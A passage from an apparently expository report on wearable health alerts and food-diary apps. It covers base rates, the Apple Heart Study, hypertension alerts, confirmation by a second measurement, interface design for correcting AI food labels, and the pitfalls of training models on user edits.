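The two columns have nearly the same number of false alerts, but the second has ten times as many true ones. At the lower base rate, even if a detector found every case, only 33% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alerts to 82%.

### The Apple Heart Study

The best-known test of rhythm alerts is the Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, which looked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that increases the risk of stroke. According to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, 419,297 people with no known history of atrial fibrillation joined through a phone app. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52%) received a notification. The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* gives a notification rate of 3.2% for those aged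 65 and over.

Participants who received a notification had a video consultation and were mailed an ECG patch to wear for up to a week. Of the 450 who returned a usable patch, 153 (34%) had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. The study's reported positive predictive value of 84% is based on notifications that arrived while the patch was recording.

The chance that a first notification is right probably lies between 34% and 84%. The 34% is probably too low because early atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so a normal week with the patch doesn't prove that the alert was false. The 84% is probably too high because only people who had already had one notification received a patch, and atrial fibrillation was far more common among them than among all wearers. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* therefore overstates the accuracy of notifications when it concludes that 84% of them correctly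 reflect the condition.

Only about a fifth of the people with a notification returned a usable patch, and they may have differed from the rest. The study also couldn't show how many cases the watch missed, because participants without a notification didn't get a patch.

### Blood pressure alerts

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared Apple's alerts for possible high blood pressure in September 2025. Apple (2025) describes how they work. About every two hours, if the wearer is sitting still, the watch records a minute of her pulse. Software gives each recording a risk score, then averages the scores over 30 days, leaving out recordings made during sleep. The watch alerts her if the average is above a threshold, but it never produces a blood pressure reading.

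Apple tested the feature on people with no diagnosis of hypertension, who also measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff twice a day for 30 days. The results for the 1,863 with enough data were:

| Average cuff reading | People | Got an alert | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated, but below hypertension | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
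| Stage 2 hypertension | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

With both stages combined, sensitivity was 41.2% and specificity was 92.3%. Apple says in its paper that the feature notifies "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which somewhat overstates the result. More than half of the false alarms went to people just below the cut-off, and Apple argues that they may benefit from the warning too.

Apple chose a threshold that limits false positives. If a false alarm leads only to a week of cuff readings, while a missed case could end in a stroke, the cost formula might give a lower threshold and so more alerts. But the feature runs in the background on very many watches, and people who get repeated false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

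The study's result excludes another 366 participants who lacked data or committed major breaches of its rules. Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?* points out that Apple's paper doesn't report whether participants could see the alerts or sought medical care during the study.

An analysis in JAMA by Jordana Cohen and colleagues used survey data on 3,983 American adults who weren't aware of having hypertension to estimate how much an Apple Watch alert raises the probability that the wearer has it. TechTarget's *Apple Watch could miss hypertension diagnoses in seniors* (2026) reports that the probability rises from 14% to 47% for someone under 30, and from 45% to 81% for someone aged 60 or over. Across all ages, 69.1% of alerts would be true, according to HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension* (2026). Because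 undiagnosed hypertension is so common, this share is more than double the 31% in the earlier example, even though the detector there was much more accurate.

Nobody tracked which of these adults received an alert. The percentages match a calculation that applies Apple's overall sensitivity and specificity to every age group. Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60, so the real percentages probably differ somewhat.

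Newer systems may miss fewer cases. In November 2026, Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* announced one that also uses the watch's accelerometer, which can detect the vibration of each heartbeat at the wrist. Popular Science's *Smartwatch blood pressure monitoring was okay. AI is making it better* reports a test on 196 people that used 24-hour cuff monitoring as the reference. The watch found 65.8% of those with hypertension, and an initial cuff reading in a doctor's office found 55.3%. A Chinese news report, *智能手表也能检测高血压了* (赵, 2026), adds that the difference was not statistically significant and that both methods had a specificity of 90%. The 65.8% isn't directly comparable with Apple's 41.2%, because the studies used different participants and reference measurements.

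### Confirmation by a better instrument

The wearer usually can't feel whether a rhythm or blood pressure alert is right, so asking her to confirm it is pointless. She can take a second measurement instead. For a rhythm alert, this can be an ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity, whereas the optical sensor detects the heartbeat indirectly from the pulse at the wrist. Some watches can record a short ECG. *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems* cites a pooled analysis of 11 studies and 4,241 people, in which the Apple Watch's ECG had a sensitivity of 94.8% and a specificity of 95% for atrial fibrillation.

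Suppose all 1,445 people with an alert in the 0.5% example record an ECG with those error rates. The ECG would be positive for 427 of the 450 people with the condition and for 50 of the 995 without it, so about 90% of the positive results would be right. If all 100,000 wearers recorded one, fewer than 9% would be. The ECG is useful as a second step because the condition is more common among people with an alert than among all wearers.

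A normal ECG is harder to interpret, because if the alert came at four in the morning and she records the ECG after breakfast, the episode may be over. A patch worn for a week has a better chance of catching the next episode. The watch also fails to classify a significant share of ECGs, according to *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables*, and a doctor then has to read them.

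Apple encourages wearers who receive a blood pressure alert to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then consult a doctor (AAFP, *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*). Adam Bress, senior author of the JAMA analysis, recommends that doctors take a careful cuff reading and then consider home or 24-hour monitoring to confirm the diagnosis (University of Utah Health, 2026).

The readings outside the doctor's office are important because a single normal reading in the office is weak evidence against hypertension. If a 65-year-old woman has an 81% chance of hypertension after an alert, a normal office reading lowers it only to about 68%, assuming the reading has the accuracy found in Google's study. This is a rough estimate, since it combines studies with different definitions of hypertension and assumes that the watch and the cuff make unrelated mistakes. But a doctor who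 sends her home after one normal reading could easily be dismissing a correct alert.

A second measurement also has to come from a more accurate instrument than the first. *Comparing wearable and nearable devices for sleep monitoring* found excellent agreement between a wrist tracker and a radar device on how long people slept, but warns that both could share the same error. For example, if both devices count lying still as sleep, both will wrongly record an hour spent lying still but awake as sleep.

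### When no alert arrives

When a condition is rare, the absence of an alert looks more informative than it is. In the 0.5% example, a wearer who gets no alert has a 99.95% chance of not having the condition, but that chance was already 99.5% before she put on the watch.

The absence of an alert is only weak evidence that a wearer doesn't have hypertension. In the JAMA analysis, it lowers the probability from 14% to 10% for people under 30 and from 45% to 34% for people aged 60 or over. Cohen and colleagues worry that false reassurance will keep some people without an alert from having their blood pressure measured. University of Utah Health notes that the usual American screening schedule still applies, with a check every three to five years for adults under 40 without other risk factors and every year from age 40.

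An alert may also be missing because the watch wasn't taking a measurement at the time. *Consumer-facing Diagnostic Sensors in a Patient with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator* reports that early Apple Watches plotted the time between heartbeats only every two to four hours. According to Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*, the rhythm feature checks for prolonged episodes, so it can miss short ones. An app should therefore distinguish between "no signs found in 30 days of data" and "not enough data to tell".

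### What false alarms cost

At Apple's error rates, 1,000 wearers under 30 would get about 58 true blood pressure alerts and 66 false ones. If everyone with an alert went straight to a doctor, more than half of the appointments would be for people without hypertension. A week of cuff readings at home could prevent many of those appointments.

These numbers cover a single 30-day period, but the watch makes a new assessment every 30 days. If the assessments were independent, 62% of people without hypertension would get at least one false alert in 12 periods. The real figure is probably much lower, because the same person's pulse tends to give similar results each time, but a 30-day study can't show how much lower. Repeated assessments should also find more true cases.

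The evidence on worry comes mostly from interviews. In *Acceptability of Wearable Digital Devices for Remote Continuous Mobility Monitoring*, a woman caring for someone with Parkinson's disease said a device that went off too easily would make her more anxious. In *Between algorithmic alerts and bodily sensations*, heart patients interviewed at one Chinese hospital wanted medical help to interpret alerts and found it unclear who was responsible for responding to them. The paper reports that the study may have missed people who had given up their device because of anxiety, so its findings may understate the problem.

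*From continuous signals to accountable care* calls on researchers to report the number of false alerts, the extra work for clinicians and the follow-up tests. Of these, Apple's validation paper reports only the number of false alerts. Without the other two, nobody can tell whether the benefit of finding more hypertension outweighs the burden of the extra appointments.

### When an app should state its uncertainty

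If the app asks "Did you get 46 minutes of deep sleep?", the wearer can only guess, as she would if asked whether her rice weighed 180 g. Her "yes" would make the number look checked when it wasn't. A second measurement isn't practical either, since few people will spend a night in a laboratory to check one entry. The app should show how uncertain the number is instead of asking her to confirm it.

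The results from Antwerp suggest how wide the range should be. On about 95% of nights, the Apple Watch's deep sleep figure would be between 86 minutes too low and 36 minutes too high. A reading of 46 minutes therefore means anything from 10 minutes to more than two hours of deep sleep, a range so wide that the app might do better to leave out the nightly figure.

Trends are more useful than single readings. *From data to action* suggests using uncertain metrics to follow trends rather than to make precise recommendations, and Engadget recommends looking at changes over a week or more. Averaging reduces only random errors, as it does in a food diary. Schyvens and colleagues recorded only one night per person, so their results can't show how much a weekly average would help.

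The app can still ask the wearer about things she knows, such as when she turned off the light or whether she lay awake reading. It can also ask how rested she feels, which sleep trackers may fail to capture (Cassella, 2026, *Scientists Discover a Serious Problem With Sleep Trackers*). If she says she feels fine after a night with "46 minutes of deep sleep", the app has no good reason to tell her otherwise.

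If an alert can be checked with a second measurement, it should also include its uncertainty. A 25-year-old who gets a blood pressure alert needs to know that only about half of such alerts at her age are right, and that a week of cuff readings will give her a much better answer.

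## Designing corrections by the user

A person wearing a sleep-tracking watch has no way to correct its figure for deep sleep, but a woman whose tofu was logged as chicken knows what is wrong with the entry. Whether she fixes it depends partly on the design of the screen. If she has to search a database, pick a unit and retype a weight, she may well leave the error in place.

### A Taiwanese meal reporter, step by step

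Sahoo, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Image Recognition Meal Reporting Among Young Adults*, tested an app that reports a whole canteen meal from one photograph. Its user goes through these steps:

1. She photographs the meal and uploads the picture to a server, where software looks for dishes it knows.
2. A white dot appears on each dish the software has recognised.
3. She taps a dot and sees up to three names, the ones with the highest confidence scores. She picks one, and the dot turns green.
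4. If none of the names fits, or a dish has no dot, she drags a square around the dish and says its name. The app again offers up to three matches, which she can accept or undo.
5. Once every dish has a name, she adds details such as the portion size and the cooking method.
6. The app shows the calories and nutrients of each dish and of the whole meal. She can change them or add a missing dish before she confirms.

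The researchers compared this app with their previous one, which had the same layout but no image recognition. Users of the previous app framed each dish by hand and said its name, then chose from up to three matches. The researchers randomly assigned 42 people aged 20 to 25 at a Taiwanese university to the two apps, 22 to image recognition and 20 to voice. Each person reported two set meals of five dishes, from a menu of 17.

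| Dish | Right with image recognition | Right with voice | Seconds with image recognition | Seconds with voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamed rice | 19 of 19 | 17 of 17 | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| Stir-fried noodles | 20 of 21 | 11 of 19 | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Cauliflower with carrot and black fungus | 16 of 20 | 11 of 17 | 24.9 | 21.7 |
| Broccoli | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 20.3 | 16.7 |
| All 17 dishes | 189 of 220 (86%) | 136 of 200 (68%) | 12.4 | 16.3 |

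The 68% is the voice group's result, but it is easy to misread because the paper's abstract mentions only the image group in the sentence that gives both percentages. A reader can take 86% for the software's accuracy and 68% for the accuracy of the finished reports.

The 86% covers the answers that people and the app reached together, after the person had picked a suggested name or spoken one, so it isn't the software's own accuracy either. The paper doesn't report how often the right name was among the three suggestions or how often people had to speak a name, so readers can't tell how many of the software's mistakes the users corrected.

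An answer also counted as wrong if it left out the cooking method or an essential ingredient. This may explain why only one person in eight reported the broccoli correctly. Students can recognize broccoli, so the errors probably came from the names they could choose from or from how complete the answer had to be.

Portion size wasn't scored, although the app prompts users for it. That is a large gap for an app that counts calories. Even for single-component dishes, the four photo apps that Li and colleagues compared had average calorie errors ranging from 47% too low to 44% too high.

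The trial was small, with 420 reports from only 42 people. The researchers had planned for 26 people in each group but recruited during pandemic restrictions. The two groups reported somewhat different mixes of dishes, but this doesn't explain the result. If the voice group had reported the image group's mix with its own accuracy on each dish, its overall accuracy would still have been about 68.5%. A more serious limit is that the trial used a fixed menu of familiar dishes, which is much easier to report than a week of ordinary eating.

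The time saving is less certain than the gain in accuracy. For the image group, timing started when the person tapped a dish, which left out the upload and the wait for the server. For the voice group, it started when the person pressed the voice button, which left out framing the dish. Image recognition saved a lot of time on simple dishes but almost none on dishes with two or three ingredients. Presumably people using it were quick when the right name was on the list and slow when they had to read the list, reject it and start again by voice.

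### When to act, ask or stay silent

This app makes the user choose a name for every dish, even for rice, which the software almost always recognises. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a more selective approach. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that she wanted help with scheduling. If the probability was high, LookOut opened her calendar and drafted an appointment. If it was moderate, LookOut asked her first, and if it was low, it did nothing.

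Two thresholds separate these three responses. Like the limits of a review band, they follow from the value of each outcome, and LookOut's users could also set them directly. The same reasoning applies to naming a dish. Let *p* be the probability that the app's best suggestion is right, and suppose that a wrong entry in the diary is as bad as 60 seconds of work:

- Filling in the name without asking costs nothing if it is right and 60 seconds if it is wrong, or 60(1 − *p*) on average.
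- Suggesting the name takes the user 2 seconds if it is right. If it is wrong, she needs 20 seconds to reject it and say the name herself. The average is 2*p* + 20(1 − *p*).
- Leaving the field blank and inviting her to say the name takes 14 seconds, whatever *p* is.

The 2 and 14 seconds are close to the trial's averages for steamed rice, while the other two figures are invented. With these figures, the app should leave the name blank if *p* is below 0.33, suggest a name between 0.33 and 0.95, and fill it in above 0.95. Steamed rice might qualify to be filled in, but 19 correct reports are too few to be sure.

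A blank entry is sometimes better than a guess because the user doesn't have to read a bad suggestion and can't accept a wrong name by mistake. But if she never fills it in, the dish adds no calories to the total. The app should therefore show that the total is incomplete, for example as "at least 420 kcal, one dish unnamed", because a missing dot on the photograph is too easy to overlook.

When software is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. A food app that can't tell two noodle dishes apart could enter "noodles" and leave the details open, so the user starts close to the right entry.

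The timing of a question matters too. LookOut waited longer after long messages, because Horvitz found that people wanted to finish reading before they dealt with their calendar. A food app has to ask some questions while the food is still on the plate. In *The Human Factor in Automated Image-Based Nutrition Apps*, Vasiloglou, van der Horst and colleagues asked 48 people to photograph everything they ate and drank for a day, and discarded 60 of the 468 recordings. Common reasons were a missing or misplaced reference card and a plate that was partly outside the picture. An app that checks the photograph immediately can ask for another one, and it can leave a question about cooking oil until the evening.

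### One name or several

A single prefilled name requires no action if it is right, but it gives the user nothing to compare it with. A list lets her recognise the right name instead of recalling and typing it. For the fried cubes, the app's classifier gave chicken a probability of 0.74 and tofu 0.21. If the app suggests only chicken, the user needs 6.7 seconds on average, based on the times above. If it lists both and each extra name takes a second to read, she needs 3.9 seconds. Adding a third name with a probability of 0.02 would raise the average to 4.5 seconds. The length of the list should therefore depend on the probabilities, and "none of these" should be as easy to tap as any name.

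Published guidelines support offering users a list of options, but they are weaker evidence than they may appear. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, condensed 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to Horvitz's principles. One is to narrow the service when in doubt, for example by offering three or four ways to complete a phrase instead of completing it. Others are to make the software's suggestions easy to dismiss and its errors easy to correct. The researchers asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of the guidelines in 20 products. Their findings showed that the guidelines were relevant to many kinds of software, but not that following them leads to fewer errors.

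Sahoo and colleagues' trial can't settle the question, because both of its apps offered up to three names. There is better evidence that people correct wrong names when an app lets them. *Validity of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Application to Identify Foods* reports a pilot study of an app that recognises food from short videos. On its own, the app identified 46% of the foods exactly, and 13% of its entries were foods that weren't there. An eater can see these errors, and after users corrected the entries, 81% to 98% of the foods were right, depending on the meal, and none of the invented foods remained.

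### The pull of the first number

People judge the weight of food badly, so they tend to start from the number on the screen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a bowl holds 480 g of lentil curry and the app shows 255 g, as ChatGPT did in an earlier test. Without the app, the user would have guessed 420 g. If she adjusts the app's number only halfway towards her own guess, she logs about 338 g, an error of 142 g instead of 60 g.

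The same pull towards the app's number helps when the app is more accurate than the user. In *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals*, people with type 1 diabetes misjudged the carbohydrate in a meal by an average of 18 g for small meals and 39 g for large ones. The app, GoCARB, was off by 10 g and 16 g respectively. Most of these people would have improved their estimates by moving towards the app's number.

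A designer therefore has to find out whether the user or the system estimates better before deciding whether to prefill the number. How strongly a prefilled number influences people's estimates in food diaries seems to be unknown, since neither Sahoo's trial nor Liu's varied the first number people saw. Asking users for their own estimate first may not be enough to prevent this influence. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who answered first still abandoned correct answers when the AI disagreed.

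Showing a range instead of a single weight also weakens the estimate's pull on the user. "Between 150 and 350 g" makes it obvious that the app hasn't measured anything, and a user who cares about the difference can weigh the food. The app can use the middle of the range for the daily total. But users who see a wide range on every dish will soon stop reading the ranges, so it makes sense to show one only where the weight noticeably changes the total.

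Users can report a portion with pictures instead of numbers. *Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches to Assess Diet* describes one interface where users choose the photograph that best matches their portion, and another where they compare the food with a credit card and shade in its area. Both tasks rely on what users can see, so they don't have to think in grams.

### Editing in one step, undo and saved meals

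To change whole milk to almond milk in an ordinary food diary, the user has to search for a new entry, choose one and set the amount again. Liu and colleagues built an app in which the user says or types what is wrong, or picks from a list of likely corrections. The software then rewrites the entry, and the user checks the result. In their example, 183 g of whole milk becomes 183 g of unsweetened almond milk, with new nutrient values.

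Thirty people corrected five meals this way and five others in MyFitnessPal. The new method took them 251 seconds and 21 clicks for five meals, compared with 318 seconds and 44 clicks in MyFitnessPal. They rated its workload at 36 out of 100, compared with 55 for MyFitnessPal, and 90% preferred it.

Part of that advantage may come from practice, because everyone used MyFitnessPal first. Nearly three quarters had never used it before the study, and experienced users would probably be faster. The researchers were also testing their own app. More importantly, a card told participants what each meal contained and how it had been prepared, so the experiment measured how easily people can enter a correction they already know about. It provides little evidence of how many errors they would notice on their own.

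When software rewrites an entry, it may also change something the user didn't mention. The app has a "View original" button for comparing the two versions. Highlighting the changed values would probably work better, because users in a hurry won't press the button. Liu and colleagues warn that a user's acceptance doesn't prove the saved entry is accurate.

Undo makes it safer for an app to act without asking. If an easy undo cuts the average harm of a wrong name from 60 seconds to 30, the threshold for filling in the name falls from 0.95 to 0.83. But undo reduces harm only if the user notices the mistake, and they may not notice a portion that is 30% too large but looks plausible. Undo also has to restore every value the edit changed, including the weight and nutrients.

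Many people eat the same breakfast most days, and an app that makes them correct the entry every morning wastes their time. Sahoo and colleagues suggest letting users select a meal they have recorded before, and Horvitz, like Amershi and colleagues, recommends remembering recent interactions. Saving a meal also makes careful measurement worthwhile. If weighing the ingredients takes a minute and the user eats the meal 20 times, that is three seconds per meal.

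A mistake in a saved meal repeats each time the user logs that meal. If a user leaves a 120 kcal tablespoon of oil out of a saved lunch that she eats five times a week, her diary will be 600 kcal short every week, and these errors don't cancel out. An app should therefore check a meal more thoroughly when the user saves it than when she logs it once, and occasionally ask whether the recipe has changed.

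### Choosing which question to ask

Users will answer only a few questions, so the app should ask the ones that improve the entry most. Suppose a dish is either steamed rice, at 1.3 kcal per gram, or fried rice, at 1.7, and weighs between 150 and 350 g. At the middle weight of 250 g, the two dishes differ by 100 kcal. At the middle energy density of 1.5 kcal per gram, the lightest and heaviest portions differ by 300 kcal. Asking about the weight therefore looks more useful, provided the user can answer.

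To compare the questions, assume that both names are equally likely and that every weight in the range is too. If the app asks nothing, it logs the middle value, 375 kcal. The table shows how far the entry is from the truth on average after each question:

| What the app asks | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 kcal |
| Steamed or fried? | 75 kcal |
| The weight, and the user has a scale | 50 kcal |
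| The weight, and the user's guess is 50 g out | 75 kcal |
| The weight, and the user's guess is 80 g out | 120 kcal |
| Both, and the user has a scale | 0 kcal |

The true weight is on average 50 g from the middle of the range. If the user's guesses are also off by 50 g on average, asking her for the weight does no better than asking for the name, which she can answer with a single tap. If her guesses are off by more than about 56 g on average and the app uses them unadjusted, the entry ends up worse than if the app had asked nothing.

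The questions also work much better together. The name alone removes 8 kcal of error and the scale alone removes 33, but together they remove all 83. An app that has a reliable weight should therefore always ask for the name when it is unsure of the food. It should ask for the name first, because the portion choices depend on the food. "One bowl" makes sense for rice but not for a pork chop.

The best question also depends on what the user is tracking. Asking about oil, or whether rice was steamed or fried, is of little use to someone who counts carbohydrates.

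Bakar, Englhardt and colleagues (2025), in *SnappyMeal*, found no conclusive evidence that asking follow-up questions improves their app's estimates of meals. By default, the app follows every meal with a question written by a language model. Four of the researchers tested this feature by answering the model's questions about 100 photographs from a public collection of measured meals. Some answers, such as that the meat was beef, improved the estimate, but others made it worse. The researchers suspect that imperfect or ambiguous answers led the model to revise estimates that had been better before.

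People who had eaten the meals might have answered better, and a test with only 100 photographs could have missed a modest benefit. The result is still a good reason to test each question separately. A designer can take a few hundred weighed meals, have the people who ate them answer the questions, and keep only the questions whose answers make the estimate more accurate.

Liu and colleagues restrict their app to four types of question, about the identity of a food, missing ingredients, added fat or sauce, and the portion. For each, a language model proposes likely answers. This is more predictable than letting a model generate any question, and the designer can switch off a type that doesn't help. Each question should have an "I don't know" button. If the user presses it, the app can keep its range, whereas a forced guess would be recorded in the diary as if the user knew the answer.

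### What corrections cost the user

At 12.4 seconds per dish, a person who eats three meals of five dishes each day would spend about three minutes a day naming the dishes, or 19 hours a year. That excludes taking the photographs and entering the portions. Bakar and colleagues interviewed four dietitians and five people who kept food diaries, and both groups said the effort was one reason people kept inaccurate records or abandoned them. One dietitian advised designers to "think about the least amount of work patients need to do". One diarist said that logging took time, energy and thought just when they were hungry.

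Extra instructions add to the burden. The app in *Assessing daily energy intake in adult women* required a white plate or a glass and a photograph taken from about 30 cm above the food. The researchers could not get participants to follow all the instructions consistently in daily life.

If correcting an entry is tedious, people may log mainly the meals that are easy to enter. A diary that includes packaged sandwiches but omits home-made stews is more misleading than one with a moderate error in every meal. When the user has little patience left, the app should accept a rough entry for the stew and mark it as rough, without asking for more detail.

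Researchers don't yet know whether easier correction keeps people logging for longer. Sahoo's participants used the app for about an hour and Liu's for about 40 minutes. Lower workload in a single session is encouraging, but someone who enjoys a new app in a laboratory may still delete it later.

**Mistaken and wishful edits.** A user can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. She may remember yesterday's lunch instead of today's, or call fried rice "steamed" because she has only 400 kcal left in her daily budget. *Navigating next-gen nutrition care using artificial intelligence-assisted dietary assessment tools* (Phalle and Gokhale, 2025) reports that adolescents tend to under-report what they eat, especially those who are overweight. Figures on under-reporting don't distinguish forgetting from wishful thinking. Sahoo and colleagues excluded dieters from their trial, leaving out the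 people with the strongest motive to understate what they ate.

A designer can reduce the temptation to lower calorie estimates by hiding the remaining calorie budget until the user has finished the correction. The app can also keep its original estimate next to the edited one, so that a user or her dietitian can see, for example, that nine of her last ten edits lowered the calories. An app that overestimates would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that the edits are wrong, but it is a good reason to weigh a few meals and check. Without that check, an app that learns from edits would also learn from the wishful ones.

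**Harm from tracking.** Bakar and colleagues interviewed five diarists, two of whom raised the danger of obsession, though the paper doesn't report that either was ill. One takes a break whenever tracking starts to feel compulsive, and the other said it can be very harmful. Five people between 18 and 24 can't show how common this is, but a correction screen that repeatedly requires a more exact number could plausibly worsen the obsession for someone with an eating disorder.

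Accuracy is the wrong goal for such a user, so the app should let her hide calories and weights and skip any question. It should also let her keep a diary of photographs or of hunger and fullness, which one of the dietitians already uses. It should never praise her for correcting an entry downwards. If she is in treatment, her clinician should decide with her whether she uses the app.

The Taiwanese app has large buttons and strong contrast, but someone with low vision would struggle with its small dots that change colour. Even the voice option requires the user to drag a square around the dish first. An app could read out "Dish two of five: fried rice, noodles or something else?" and accept a spoken answer. Portion pictures would also need a spoken equivalent, such as the number of spoonfuls. Everyone in the trial was between 20 and 25, so its high ratings for ease of use are weak evidence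 of how easy older or disabled users would find the app.

A user may also see the food clearly but not know what it is, and then choose at random from a list of three unfamiliar names. A second person can help such users. Phalle and Gokhale describe a study of 20 adolescents with intellectual or developmental disabilities, in which photographs revealed wrong portion sizes and missing details in written food records. The participants photographed only about two thirds of their meals and snacks, so a carer would still have to ask about the rest.

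### When confirmation should be compulsory

In a diary used for weekly trends, confirmation should usually be optional, because a user who had to confirm every entry would learn to tap without reading. An unconfirmed entry can count towards the total with a mark next to it, and the user can correct it later or not at all.

Confirmation should be compulsory when an error could do serious harm before the user has a chance to correct it. The clearest example is an app that calculates an insulin dose from a photographed meal. If the harm from a wrong entry in the threshold calculation were equivalent to 6,000 seconds of work instead of 60, the app could fill in a food's name without asking only if it were at least 99.97% likely to be right, and no food classifier can reliably identify such cases. The same applies to an app that tells someone with a soya allergy that a dish is safe.

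The evidence on food names strongly supports requiring users to check them before a dose. *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals* describes a test of GoCARB in which the app recognised all three foods on the plate in only 68 of 114 cases. Users had to correct a name in the other 46 (40%). Today's software would do better, but even a much lower error rate would be too high for automatic dosing.

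The app should ask the user to confirm each food by name, which takes only a couple of seconds. It should not make her enter her own carbohydrate estimate, because participants in the GoCARB test estimated carbohydrate less accurately than the app did. She should weigh the food if the range of possible amounts would change the dose noticeably. If she has no scale and the range is too wide, the app should decline to calculate a dose and leave her to count as she normally does, with her clinician's advice.

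The drawback of that last rule is that people will go back to unaided guesses, which were less accurate in that test, if the app often declines or takes too long. A compulsory check therefore has to be short, and it should look different from the everyday screen for naming dishes, so that users who tap through that screen out of habit notice that this tap leads to an injection.

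## What happens to corrections afterwards

When a woman using a food diary app changes a photo's label from "chicken" to "tofu", she corrects one diary entry. The app may also use her edit to suggest tofu the next time she photographs pale fried cubes, and the company may add it to the training data for a model that serves every user. The edit may be good enough for her own diary but too unreliable for training the shared model.

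### What each use of an edit requires

She only needs to know better than the app to correct the diary. If she is wrong, the mistake affects only her own record, and she can change it back.

The app can adjust its later suggestions to her only if she eats similar things again and names them consistently. If she always calls her porridge "the usual", the app can learn that, even if nobody else would use that name.

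Training a shared model requires labels that are true for other people, a fair sample of meals and the user's permission. If regulators have cleared the app as a medical device, they may also have to approve the change to the model. The app should record which values the user supplied herself. In the app that Liu and colleagues built, a single remark about the milk makes the software rewrite the food, the portion and the nutrients. If the company stored that whole entry as "corrected by the user", it would train its next model on portion weights that its own software had produced.

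### A thousand meals

Suppose users log 1,000 meals and the app gets 200 of them wrong. Users correct 60 of these entries, but they also change 20 correct entries to wrong ones, so a quarter of the 80 edited labels are false. The company sees a correction rate of 8%, although the app's true error rate was 20%. After the edits, 160 entries are wrong, because users left 140 errors unfixed and introduced 20 new ones.

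The correction rate would also be 8% if the app had made only 80 errors and users had fixed them all. The company can't tell these situations apart by counting edits.

Users' own accounts of what they ate are often wrong too. Joyce and colleagues describe a study in which American adults reported what they had eaten and researchers knew the true answer. When people entered the foods themselves, 66% matched, compared with 75% when an interviewer asked the questions. They were working from memory, so someone correcting an entry with the plate in front of her should do better.

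The errors that users fix are also an unrepresentative sample of all errors, because people can fix only what they notice. Suppose half of the app's errors are wrong names, which are easy to see, and half are wrong amounts, which are hard to see. The edits might then divide like this:

| | Wrong names | Wrong amounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the app | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors that users fix | 55 | 5 | 60 |
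| Right entries that users spoil | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Entries wrong after the edits | 50 | 110 | 160 |
| Share of edited labels that are false | 8% | 75% | 25% |

The split between names and amounts is invented, but it follows from what people can judge. Names make up half of the errors and 92% of the successful fixes. Edits to amounts add more errors than they fix, because people guess weights badly and some wish their portions were smaller. A company with these figures could train on the edited names but should leave out the edited amounts.

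### Why silence is not confirmation

Of the 920 entries that nobody edited, 140 (about 15%) are wrong. A user may have left an entry alone because she checked it and it was right, but she may also have missed an error, decided that fixing it was too much trouble, or never opened the entry.

Reviewers correct fewer errors when correcting them takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark errors. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect.

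A correction rate depends on the editing screen as well as the model. If a redesign adds a step to the editing form, users will probably make fewer edits, and the company may conclude that its model has improved.

Some people also make more edits than others. In the same experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked automation. If that also holds for food diaries, a model trained on edits will learn mostly from the meals of sceptical users.

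Siirtola and Röning (2019), in *Incremental Learning to Personalize Human Activity Recognition Models*, measured what happens when software treats its own unchecked answers as true. Their models used phone sensors to recognise activities such as walking and cycling. The researchers adapted each model to a new person in three ways and compared the results with a general model:

| Source of labels for the new person's data | Average accuracy |
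|---|---|
| None (general model) | 87.0% |
| The model's own answers, unchecked | 89.1% |
| The model's answers, with the person labelling uncertain cases | 94.0% |
| The person labels everything | 96.5% |

Learning from unchecked answers produced an average gain of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 7.0 when the person labelled the uncertain cases. Those cases made up between 7% and 18% of the total, depending on the algorithm. Unchecked answers did worst where the general model couldn't recognise an activity at all, because the personal model then learned from the general model's wrong labels.

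The researchers took the user's answers from labels in three existing data sets covering 47 people instead of asking anyone, so they assumed a user who always answers and is always right. Real users would give the model some false labels, and the gain would be smaller.

### When retraining makes hidden errors worse

Suppose the food company retrains its model on the edited names, which cuts naming errors from 100 to 50. If users behave as before, the correction rate falls from 8% to about 5%. The true error rate falls from 20% to 15%, and two thirds of the remaining errors are wrong amounts, which users rarely report. Each further round of retraining on edits will have less effect on the errors that matter most.

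If the company also trains on the edited amounts, the model may get worse, because three quarters of those labels are false. If most of the false ones lower the portion, the new model will learn to underestimate.

A test with fall detectors shows how much damage one-sided feedback can do. For *Personalized Fall Detection by Balancing Data with Selective Feedback Using Contrastive Learning*, Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave ten people smartwatches that detect falls. Each person wore one at home for three hours a day over six days. After every alert, the watch displayed a prompt for the wearer to report whether they had really fallen. Missed falls produced no prompt, so nearly all the feedback concerned false alarms during ordinary movements.

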